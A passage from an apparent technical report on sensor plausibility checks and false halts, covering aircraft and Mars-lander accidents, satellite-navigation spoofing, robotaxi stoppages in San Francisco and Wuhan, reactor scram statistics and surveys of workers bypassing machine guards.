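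The computers also had a plausibility limit. If the angle they were using went outside a range of −10 to +30 degrees, they disabled one of the two functions that pushed the nose down. But they applied the limit to the average, which was 26 degrees. The original reading of 50.6 degrees would have exceeded it.

Simulations confirmed that the spikes could produce the recorded elevator movements. The unit probably created many of the spikes by attaching one quantity's value to another quantity's label. ATSB could not determine what triggered the mislabelling. It examined software faults, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval communication station near the flight path, and found each unlikely. It had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

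The same unit had malfunctioned on the same aircraft in September 2006. Technicians tested it, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. This is the restart problem described earlier, in which a sensor passes a test after an alarm but may still be faulty.

Airbus issued a new procedure for crews and redesigned the algorithm. The procedure was in use by December 2008, when another unit developed the same fault on a different Qantas A330. The crew shut down the unit's air-data part after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. The unit's manufacturer had not identified the cause of the fault, so it changed the built-in tests to make the fault easier to detect.

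Both MCAS and the A330's protection intervened when the aircraft was not stalling. These interventions were equivalent to false halts rather than missed detections, and they caused the harm. An enforcement layer that can override the AI can also cause harm by intervening wrongly, so the readings that trigger it need as much checking as those that guide the AI.

### Two frozen vanes against a working one

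Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, France, for an end-of-lease check flight. Three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack vanes. FlightGlobal reports that water entered at least two of the three vanes and later froze.

According to the BEA, vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving while the aircraft was flying level at 32,000 feet. They had stuck at normal cruise angles, so they agreed with each other and outvoted the third vane, which still worked. The pilots didn't know this when they deliberately slowed the aircraft, at a fairly low altitude, to check its low-speed protection. The protection depended on the frozen vanes and did not activate. The aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died.

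Airbus had considered a similar failure when it designed the A330 and the related A340. If two angle-of-attack readings were wrong by similar amounts, the computers would reject the correct one and average the other two. The ATSB notes that Airbus accepted this because it considered a simultaneous failure of two air-data units or related components "extremely improbable". The aircraft at Perpignan was a different model, but the same assumption is risky wherever a single maintenance job can affect every vane.

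Comparing the vane readings with a predicted angle of attack would have been more likely to reveal the fault. As an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack has to rise to maintain lift. Two vanes that stay still while the speed falls are therefore inconsistent with the aircraft's motion, even though they agree with each other. This check needs a reliable airspeed reading, which is not always available, as the next case shows.

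Flight Safety Foundation adds that the crew's lack of training and experience in check flights contributed to the accident. The investigators recommended tighter rules for such flights. Those rules would make crews less likely to test a protection at low altitude but would not stop two frozen vanes from outvoting a good one.

### Correct alarms, unsafe responses

Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 to 60 knots, and the other displays followed moments later. When the computers detected that the speeds disagreed, they disconnected the autopilot and changed to alternate law, a mode with fewer automatic protections (BEA, *Final Report*, 2012).

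Ice was a common cause here too, but the comparison worked because the ice did not affect every probe in the same way at the same moment.

The captain of Air France Flight 447 was resting. Neither of the two copilots called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The nose rose beyond 10 degrees. The aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly safely within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. It stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

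A validity check made recovery harder. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The computers on flight 447 correctly rejected the airspeed readings. But an airliner cannot halt in flight, and the automation left two surprised pilots to keep it steady. They did not use the procedure that sets a known nose angle and engine power, which keep the aircraft flying without an airspeed reading. A trusted back-up controller could in principle hold those settings using inertial sensors, which ice on the probes does not affect. That might have given the crew more time, though it is unknown whether it would have saved the flight.

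Regulators required airlines to replace the type of probe involved. The BEA recommended more realistic crew training, better flight information on the instruments and a review of the stall warning at very low speeds, according to Flying.

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander had no crew to take over. On 19 October 2016, it opened its parachute above Mars at about twice the speed of sound and swung faster than its inertial sensor could measure, so the sensor saturated. *ExoMars 2016*, the agency's public inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces what happened next.

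The lander was swinging back and forth, but while the sensor signalled saturation, the software treated it as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate. This false rotation added an error of about 165 degrees to the software's estimate of the lander's orientation, making it almost upside down. The engineers had believed that the saturation signal would last only 15 milliseconds. At 200 degrees a second, that would have caused an error of 3 degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

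The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this distance to altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. For an estimated tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km would become an altitude of about −3.6 km.

A consistency check detected the conflict between the radar and the inertial estimate. After more than five seconds of disagreement, the software used the radar data anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The software also kept the false orientation. The calculated altitude was negative, which is below any limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released it. The engines fired for three seconds before the software switched them off, at a real altitude of about 3.7 km. The lander hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

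The designers had assumed that any disagreement between the radar and the orientation estimate would be caused by a radar error. In this case the evidence suggested that the radar was right, because it was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down.

The Schiaparelli inquiry board recommended basic plausibility checks for later landers, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. It also recommended back-up modes, because a lander that rejects a reading still has to land. The board believed that Schiaparelli could have derived most of its orientation from the radar and might still have landed safely.

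### Spoofed and jammed satellite navigation

News reports often use "jamming" to mean spoofing as well. Spoofing also leaves investigators with less evidence than a mechanical failure does, because a false signal breaks no parts and the transmitter may be in a war zone.

In December 2025, India's civil aviation minister confirmed a case of spoofing to parliament, saying that some flights approaching Delhi had reported it while using satellite-based landing procedures for one runway. The crews used contingency procedures, and traffic continued normally on runways with conventional ground-based aids. The aircraft had another way to find the runway that did not depend on satellites. In its 2026 bulletin, EASA reported more disruptive effects elsewhere, including false terrain warnings.

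The evidence from ships is weaker. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Tracking data showed its reported position jumping away from its course, and maritime analysts blamed GPS jamming. Such jumps suggest spoofing, although a jammed receiver can also give erratic positions before it loses the signal. The analysts inferred the link to the grounding from tracking data, not from the findings of an official investigation.

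A month later, the oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during widespread interference with satellite navigation. Two days earlier, tracking data had wrongly placed *Front Eagle* on land in Iran. But the first official account, from the United Arab Emirates, attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Although false positions in the area were well documented, they were only suspected of contributing to the collision.

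Reports of jamming can be doubtful. On 1 September 2025, the European Commission said that jamming had disrupted a flight carrying its president to Bulgaria the day before. But according to flight-tracking data, the aircraft's transponder transmitted good satellite-signal quality values throughout the flight. An enforcement layer that stores raw signal measurements as well as its final decisions would make such disputes easier to settle.

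### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports describe missed detections and harmful responses but rarely a halt that prevented an injury, because authorities investigate when something has gone wrong. A successful detection can go unnoticed even by the crew, as when the A330's flight computers rejected a deviating unit without displaying a message.

Investigators do sometimes find earlier cases in which the same fault caused no accident:

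- The Turkish aircraft's altimeter had given trouble twice in its previous eight landings, according to DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*.
- The Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on the flight before the crash, as *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* records. The crew's defect report was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault.
- Several other flights had produced the same messages about inconsistent airspeeds as Air France 447, ATSB notes.
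- Of the three known cases of the Qantas unit's fault, only one led to a pitch-down.

These cases are known mostly because people looked for them after a later accident. They show that the same false reading can be harmless on one flight and fatal on another, but they are too incomplete to calculate a success rate from for any check. The ATSB reports a rate of one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, but nobody recorded how many false readings the algorithm handled correctly in that time. On the accident flight alone, the recorder captured more than 40 angle-of-attack spikes, and the aircraft pitched down twice.

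Hindsight also makes it easy to underestimate how many false alarms an extra check would cause. A limit on sudden changes in height would have caught the faulty altimeter on the Turkish Airlines flight, but a limit set too tight would also reject correct readings when an aircraft crosses a cliff. An accident report can identify a missing check, but it may not show how often that check would interrupt flights with working sensors.

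The table groups the seven accidents by how the check failed. It omits the shipping cases because interference is only suspected to have played a role in them. The number of accidents in each group does not indicate how common that kind of failure is.

| How the check failed | Accident | False reading | What the automation did | Main response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | One vane 21 degrees too high; one about 59 degrees above the other | Repeatedly pushed the nose down | MCAS now compares both vanes |
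| No comparison | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Height of −8 feet at 1,950 feet | Reduced engine power | Board urged stronger advice to crews |
| Comparison defeated by a common cause | XL Airways Germany 888T | Two vanes frozen at normal cruise angles | Failed to activate the low-speed protection | Investigators recommended tighter rules for check flights |
| Detection too late or filtered out | Qantas 72 | Brief spikes to 50.6 degrees | Pushed the nose down twice | Airbus redesigned the algorithm |
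| Correct detection, unsafe response | Air France 447 | Airspeed falling from 275 to 60 knots | Handed control to an unprepared crew | Airlines replaced probes; BEA recommended better training |
| Correct detection, unsafe response | Schiaparelli | Orientation wrong by 165 degrees, giving a negative altitude | Released the parachute and cut the engines too early | Inquiry recommended plausibility checks and back-up modes |

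## Records of halts in service and what they cost

Emergency-call logs, company filings and recall notices record halts that accident reports leave out. Some of the most detailed records are about one Saturday in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, programs its vehicles to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a vehicle also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer.

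Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services. The first lights failed around noon, and for some hours the vehicles had little trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some vehicles stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

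A small rise in requests can cause a very large rise in waiting. Suppose that 20 employees answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so that together they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, a vehicle seldom waits long. At 50, the queue grows by ten vehicles every minute. After half an hour 300 vehicles are waiting, and the next one to ask will stand still for seven and a half minutes. (These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per vehicle.)

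Waiting vehicles hold up others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a junction could require moving particular vehicles first. This is difficult for a system that handles each vehicle's request separately.

### Vehicles or stops?

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. That number cannot be right, because Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the company's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800.

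Waymo's filing reports 1,593 "stoppage events", or about two per vehicle. The Commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) also reports nearly 1,600 stoppages from the same hearing.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, someone had to fetch the vehicle. This is consistent with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. Some of those vehicles had already parked out of the way.

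The 1,593 stops each lasted two minutes or more, so the vehicles stood still for at least 53 hours. The true total is probably much higher, but Waymo has not published the durations. Not all the stops were vehicle failures. Waymo points out that the count includes ordinary traffic jams and vehicles queuing behind others, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the remote help was necessary.

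### What the city paid

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that stops new rides but does not move vehicles that are already stuck.

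In the most serious delay, an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo vehicle. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

Waymo vehicles also obstructed crews at two fires. At the substation fire, firefighters had to move a vehicle to make room for more engines. At the other, a vehicle blocked a street that a fire crew needed, and a dispatcher who had called to have it removed was still on hold about ten minutes later.

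Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Emergency calls from the public were running about 40% above the daily average, and most had nothing to do with driverless vehicles. Time on hold took dispatchers away from a queue that the blackout had already lengthened.

Immobile vehicles also blocked public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, one of them for 41 minutes.

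The two filings disagree in places, including on how many vehicles emergency crews moved by hand. Waymo knew of two, while the city documented at least four. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the city wanted mandatory emergency plans and Waymo argued that the event required no new rules. SFMTA also concedes that its staff kept poor records during the emergency and that it cannot cleanly separate the vehicles' effects from those of the blackout. The timed delays are the firmest evidence because they come from minute-by-minute dispatch logs.

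### Loosening the check

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A company manager told the March hearing that vehicles no longer need to request confirmation at a dark traffic light in a marked region.

With this change of threshold, the vehicles now accept a somewhat higher chance of a bad crossing in return for far fewer halts. The extra information makes that reasonable, because a power cut across the whole district would explain a dark light. But the mark relaxes a check for many vehicles at once, so a mistaken or malicious mark could do more harm than a single misread light. The system that sets the mark therefore needs its own protection.

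The city continued to complain after the change. After gridlock involving Waymo vehicles on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked California to set statewide standards for driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, and rear-end collisions were reported. Authorities then suspended permits, and the service restarted later.

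The police gave the preliminary cause as a system failure, which could mean a crashed server, a bad software update or a fault on board. According to other accounts, still unconfirmed, the vehicles had lost contact with the cloud. The draft of China's new standard, described earlier, covered that kind of loss.

The cause affects how an enforcement layer should be designed. If the vehicles stopped because a remote service stopped responding, a better on-board fallback might have driven them to the roadside. If the on-board software failed in every vehicle, the fallback would have needed to run on separate hardware.

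No investigator has linked the Wuhan or the San Francisco event to spoofing or a sensor fault. Both events are evidence of the consequences of halts, but not of how often a sensor check raises a false alarm.

### Why simultaneous halts cost more

Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews, and each crew takes half an hour to fetch a stopped vehicle. If 100 vehicles stop on different days, each waits half an hour, for a total of 50 vehicle-hours. If all 100 stop together, the last ones wait five hours and the total is 275 vehicle-hours. That is more than five times as much waiting, not counting the delay when stopped vehicles obstruct the crews.

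The cost of a false halt in the expected-cost rule therefore depends on how many vehicles halt at about the same time. A check that sometimes misfires on one vehicle may cause little disruption, but one that misfires whenever it snows, or after a faulty update, can stop the whole fleet within an hour, even though the two may average the same number of false halts per year.

Designers can make halts less disruptive without making the check less sensitive. Vehicles might finish crossing a junction before they stop, or pull into a side street while their remaining sensors still work well enough to do so. The operator can also release updates to a few vehicles at a time, so that a version that halts too readily strands, say, ten vehicles instead of a thousand.

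Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that safety researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want extra permit requirements for operators with large fleets. This makes sense because doubling a fleet without adding crews or remote staff doubles the number of vehicles that can halt together and makes each one wait longer for help.

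### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, is a closer example of false detection. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Owners described sudden braking at highway speed, often several times in one drive. By May, NHTSA had received 758 complaints.

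The first figure works out at about one complaint a year for every 900 cars, if all of them were on the road throughout. This differs from the rate of false braking because most drivers who experience it never write to a regulator, and some who do may have failed to notice a real hazard. A Tesla driver can also override the braking by pressing the accelerator, which a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi cannot do.

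A smaller Tesla case has a documented cause. In October 2021, the company recalled 11,704 cars running a test version of its driving software. An update had interrupted communication between two onboard chips, and the software then calculated false speeds for nearby vehicles, which set off collision warnings and emergency braking with no danger ahead. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The sensors were working, but the computer that processed their data produced the false values, so comparing the raw readings would not have revealed them.

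Sudden stops have injured people. NHTSA investigated Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, after two of its test vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists hit them from behind, causing minor injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025. NHTSA had earlier investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three collisions in which a vehicle with a safety driver aboard braked hard because another road user was approaching fast from behind. The detection was correct, but braking was the wrong response because it makes a collision more likely in that situation. Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles over the problem in 2024.

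Sometimes a machine halts for an object that is real but harmless. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The taxi stayed put until someone removed the cone. The activists needed no laser or radio, and comparing sensors would not have helped because the cone was really there.

The most damaging error of this kind occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the vehicle pulled over, as it would after a minor bump, and dragged her about 6 m. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Moving to the roadside is usually better than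 stopping in a lane, but not when someone is under the vehicle.

### The opposite error

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so its software suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it travelled nearly 20 m during the one-second delay that followed.

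Braking at that point would probably have reduced the speed of the impact without preventing it. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. But Uber had relied on her to respond to hazards while braking was suppressed, and did not alert her when the delay began.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 also involve vehicles that kept going. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the recall notice attributed this partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

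The problem recurred in early November, when three Waymo vehicles entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and on 11 November California barred the company's driverless vehicles from all freeways in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the United States.

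Waymo issued two more recalls that month, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The other was for junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer who then briefly disappeared from its view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

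These recalls came after the blackout, but their timing is not evidence that Waymo's changes for dark traffic lights caused them. Recognising a row of cones on a freeway is a different task from crossing an unlit junction.

Flooded streets allow a closer comparison because the same fleet made both errors there. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. That November, its vehicles stopped at flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic until the company paused the service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It is unknown whether the update made the vehicles less likely to enter water. Another vehicle had driven into a flood in Atlanta after the update, so such a change could not fully explain the fleet's behavior.

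### Losing permission to operate

The freeway ban shows that a regulator can restrict a whole fleet after a handful of incidents. Waymo had allowed driverless freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Koopman expects the main loss to be airport trips, because the routes on ordinary streets are slow.

Permits were at stake in Wuhan because vehicles had stopped and in California because they had not, so an operator can't protect its licence simply by making its vehicles more or less likely to halt. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles. Any vehicle already inside must leave, and violations can lead to restrictions or suspension, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks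 and Transit*. A vehicle that halts and stays inside such an area would appear to break the rule.

The cost of local opposition is harder to estimate in dollars. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority cited emergency calls about obstructed traffic as early as January 2023, when it asked the state to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout San Francisco.

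### Industries that count their shutdowns

No robotaxi company publishes a rate of false halts. Waymo reports its stoppages to California every quarter but claims confidentiality for the data. Public records are much better for nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts each reactor's unplanned scrams (rapid shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under ten months of continuous running. A reactor with more than three in that time gets additional inspections.

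Automatic reactor shutdowns, or scrams, fell worldwide from nearly two per 7,000 hours in 1990 to about 0.6 in the 2010s, or roughly one every 12,000 hours, according to the World Association of Nuclear Operators. By comparison, detector B in the earlier fleet example gave a false alarm every 5,000 vehicle-hours. The scram figure includes justified shutdowns, so the rate of false ones must be lower still. Reactors kept their automatic protection throughout, so the decline is good evidence that an industry can greatly reduce needless halts without switching off the checks.

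The reactor rate is not a good estimate for a warehouse vehicle. A reactor stays in one place, its operators know its normal behaviour in great detail, and it can have several sensors for every important quantity. It also doesn't meet obstacles, such as a pallet left in a vehicle's path.

In March 2008, false data shut down a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. An engineer had updated the software on a computer in the business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system, and the safety system treated the missing values as a drop in the cooling-water level. *The Washington Post* reported that the reactor was out of service for 48 hours. At roughly 900 megawatts, it would have generated about 43,000 megawatt-hours in that time, worth just over $2 million at an assumed price of $50 a megawatt-hour.

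A reactor cannot always restart as soon as engineers have found the cause of a shutdown. After a shutdown from high power, xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel for several hours and may delay the restart by a day or more. The Commission also separately counts scrams with complications, in which the crew has to deal with further equipment problems during the shutdown.

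Oil and gas companies have pooled equipment failure records since the 1980s in a database called OREDA, which includes spurious stops as a type of failure. The records cover individual pumps, valves and detectors, so engineers have to calculate a plant's rate of false halts with formulas like those above. The loss per halt is easier to estimate. A 12-hour halt on a platform that produces 100,000 barrels a day defers 50,000 barrels, worth $3.5 million at $70 a barrel. Much of that income may arrive later, because the oil is still in the reservoir.

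Restarting a plant can be more dangerous than running it. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were starting up a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the tower's level sensor had shown the liquid falling while it was rising, and that a separate high-level alarm had failed to sound. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The maintenance shutdown was planned, but restarting after a false halt can involve many of the same steps, with less time to prepare.

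A shutdown that looks spurious may be the first sign of an attack. In August 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down the process for no obvious reason. The security company FireEye later reported that intruders had been trying to install their own code on the controllers. A comparison between redundant processors failed, and the controllers went to their safe state. The plant's operators had taken an earlier shutdown that June for an ordinary fault and restarted while the intruders still had access. An operator who records every unexplained halt as a nuisance will overestimate the rate of false halts and may miss an attack.

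### The costs side by side

Most of the figures below come from single bad days or incidents. They help estimate how bad a halt can be, but using them as the average cost in the expected-cost rule would make almost any check look too expensive. The last row includes a penalty for failing to stop because regulators have punished both errors.

| Type of cost | Best figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
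| Delay | 41 minutes for one public-transport vehicle; at least 53 vehicle-hours of standing still across the fleet | San Francisco blackout: SFMTA; calculated from Waymo's count of stops |
| Retrieval | At least 63 manual retrievals | San Francisco blackout: SFCTA |
| Collision | Two motorcyclists with minor injuries; further rear-end collisions reported in Wuhan, without a confirmed number | NHTSA's investigation of Zoox; reports from Wuhan |
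| Blocked emergency services | One ambulance 40 minutes late; vehicles in the way at two fires | San Francisco blackout: SFMTA |
| Lost output | 48 hours, or about 43,000 megawatt-hours | Hatch reactor, 2008; output calculated from its approximate capacity |
| Lost permission to operate | Permits suspended after the Wuhan halts; all California freeways closed to driverless Waymo vehicles from 11 November 2026 for failing to stop | Authorities in China; CBS News |

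## Studies of how people respond to false halts

Frequent false halts may also lead people to weaken the check. Staff may restart a vehicle without looking for a fault, or disconnect the check, and designers may loosen its limits. Any of these would lead to missed detections. Ye warns of this in process plants, but the best figures on disabled safety equipment come from surveys about factory machines.

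### Bypassed machine guards

Many machine tools have an interlocked guard, such as a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker can defeat the switch by unscrewing the part on the door that operates it and leaving that part plugged into the switch, so the door always registers as closed.

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers, analysed 940 questionnaires, mostly about metalworking firms. About 65% came from inspectors and safety specialists, and the rest from people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed 14% of safeguards permanently and 23% temporarily, or about 37% in total. These estimates were based on opinion and varied widely. The firms' own safety specialists put the total at about 32%.

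DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, published a newer survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. It covers 839 people, mostly safety professionals, who answered between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 10% of machines had permanently bypassed safeguards and 17% had temporarily bypassed ones, or 27% in total. In woodworking and metalworking the total was 40%. The two surveys don't show whether bypassing has become more or less common, because the first asked about safeguards and the second about machines, which may have several safeguards each. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people already concerned about bypassing.

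Apfeld and colleagues asked respondents in their own words why workers bypass safeguards, and sorted the 1,605 reasons they gave.

| Reason | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or performance targets | 226 | 14% |
| Ignoring, underestimating or not knowing the danger | 179 | 11% |
| Poor ergonomics of the machine or safeguard | 177 | 11% |
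| Making particular tasks, such as setting up, easier | 153 | 10% |
| Making the work simpler | 122 | 8% |
| Raising output | 118 | 7% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

False halts are not a separate category. Some may be included under "saving time", but a guard also slows work when it functions correctly, because the machine stops whenever someone opens the door. In the newer survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as a task for which workers most often bypass safeguards, 52% named setting up and 51% named repair. Workers often need to watch the machine closely while it moves during these tasks. A small British study published by HSE, the workplace safety regulator, also found that workers bypassed safeguards when setting up machines and removing metal chips.

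Apfeld and colleagues also collected details of 202 machines with bypassed safeguards. Bypassing a safeguard had taken 12 minutes on average. When workers had bypassed one for a particular task, they left it bypassed during automatic operation in 69% of cases. On a six-point scale of danger, operators rated the bypasses at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated them at 4.2. Accidents had occurred at 27 of the machines, though not necessarily because of the bypass.

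Workers seem to tolerate devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats better than movable guards. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said so of the other devices. DGUV explains that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. An enforcement layer should have the same advantage, because it does not interfere with the work until it halts the machine, but it would lose that advantage if it halted a vehicle needlessly every hour.

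### Experiments on unreliable alarms

Experimenters can vary the share of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The others tended to respond to all the alarms or to none.

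False alarms also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues found that participants responded to warnings more slowly when a smaller share of them was true.

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms are more harmful than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a tracking display while an automated aid watched for system failures. An aid prone to false alarms reduced overall performance more than one prone to misses. It made students less willing to act on an alarm and to trust the aid when it was silent. Misses appeared to affect only their trust in the aid when it was silent.

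In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automation*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that misses and false alarms had similar effects in a target-detection task. Errors damaged trust when they involved targets that participants found easy to judge themselves. If the same applies to halts, a vehicle that stops in a visibly empty aisle will lose its operators' trust faster than one that stops in thick dust.

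Unlike these alarms, an automatic halt stops the vehicle whether or not anyone trusts it. Mistrust matters afterwards, when someone decides whether to look for a fault before restarting. Suppose the share of halts that staff investigate equals the share that are justified, which in the invented fleet described earlier was 4.5% for the sensitive detector A and 29% for detector B. Detector A catches 95% of failures, but staff would investigate only about 4% of all failures. With detector B, which catches 80%, they would investigate about 23%, so the less sensitive detector would lead to more repairs.

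That calculation is only a warning about what might happen. It extrapolates to a share of true alarms well below the lowest in the experiment, and a persistent fault would probably halt the vehicle again after a restart. Students in a brief laboratory task also have less to lose from ignoring an alarm than a technician whose colleague could be injured.

### False terrain warnings

Airline crews face a similar decision when interference with satellite navigation causes false terrain warnings. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning over flat land or at cruising height. On many airliners, the crew can turn off the map-based warnings and keep simpler ones based on the radio altimeter. But the radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, so these warnings may come much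 later when a steep mountainside is ahead.

In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA recommends that operators assess the risks to terrain warnings before flying into areas with GNSS interference, and that crews follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) includes a proposal to work through the UN's aviation agency to harmonise how airlines and air traffic control deal with false terrain warnings. Airport Industry-News' *EASA publishes plan to mitigate risks posed by GNSS interference* reports that an EASA workshop had also called for technical ways to reduce these false warnings.

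It is unclear how often crews have inhibited the function. Crews made the steep, uncoordinated climbs mentioned earlier because they obeyed the false warning. Terrain warnings also take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew climbing needlessly towards another aircraft may get less warning of that aircraft.

A crew can safely disbelieve some of these warnings, such as one at 35,000 feet, about 6,000 feet above the summit of Everest. The decision is harder during an approach, when the ground is close. According to EASA, false positions can persist after the aircraft has left the area of interference, including during approach. A crew that inhibits the function in cruise therefore has a reason to leave it off during approach, when a real warning would be most valuable.

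### The braking delay in Uber's software

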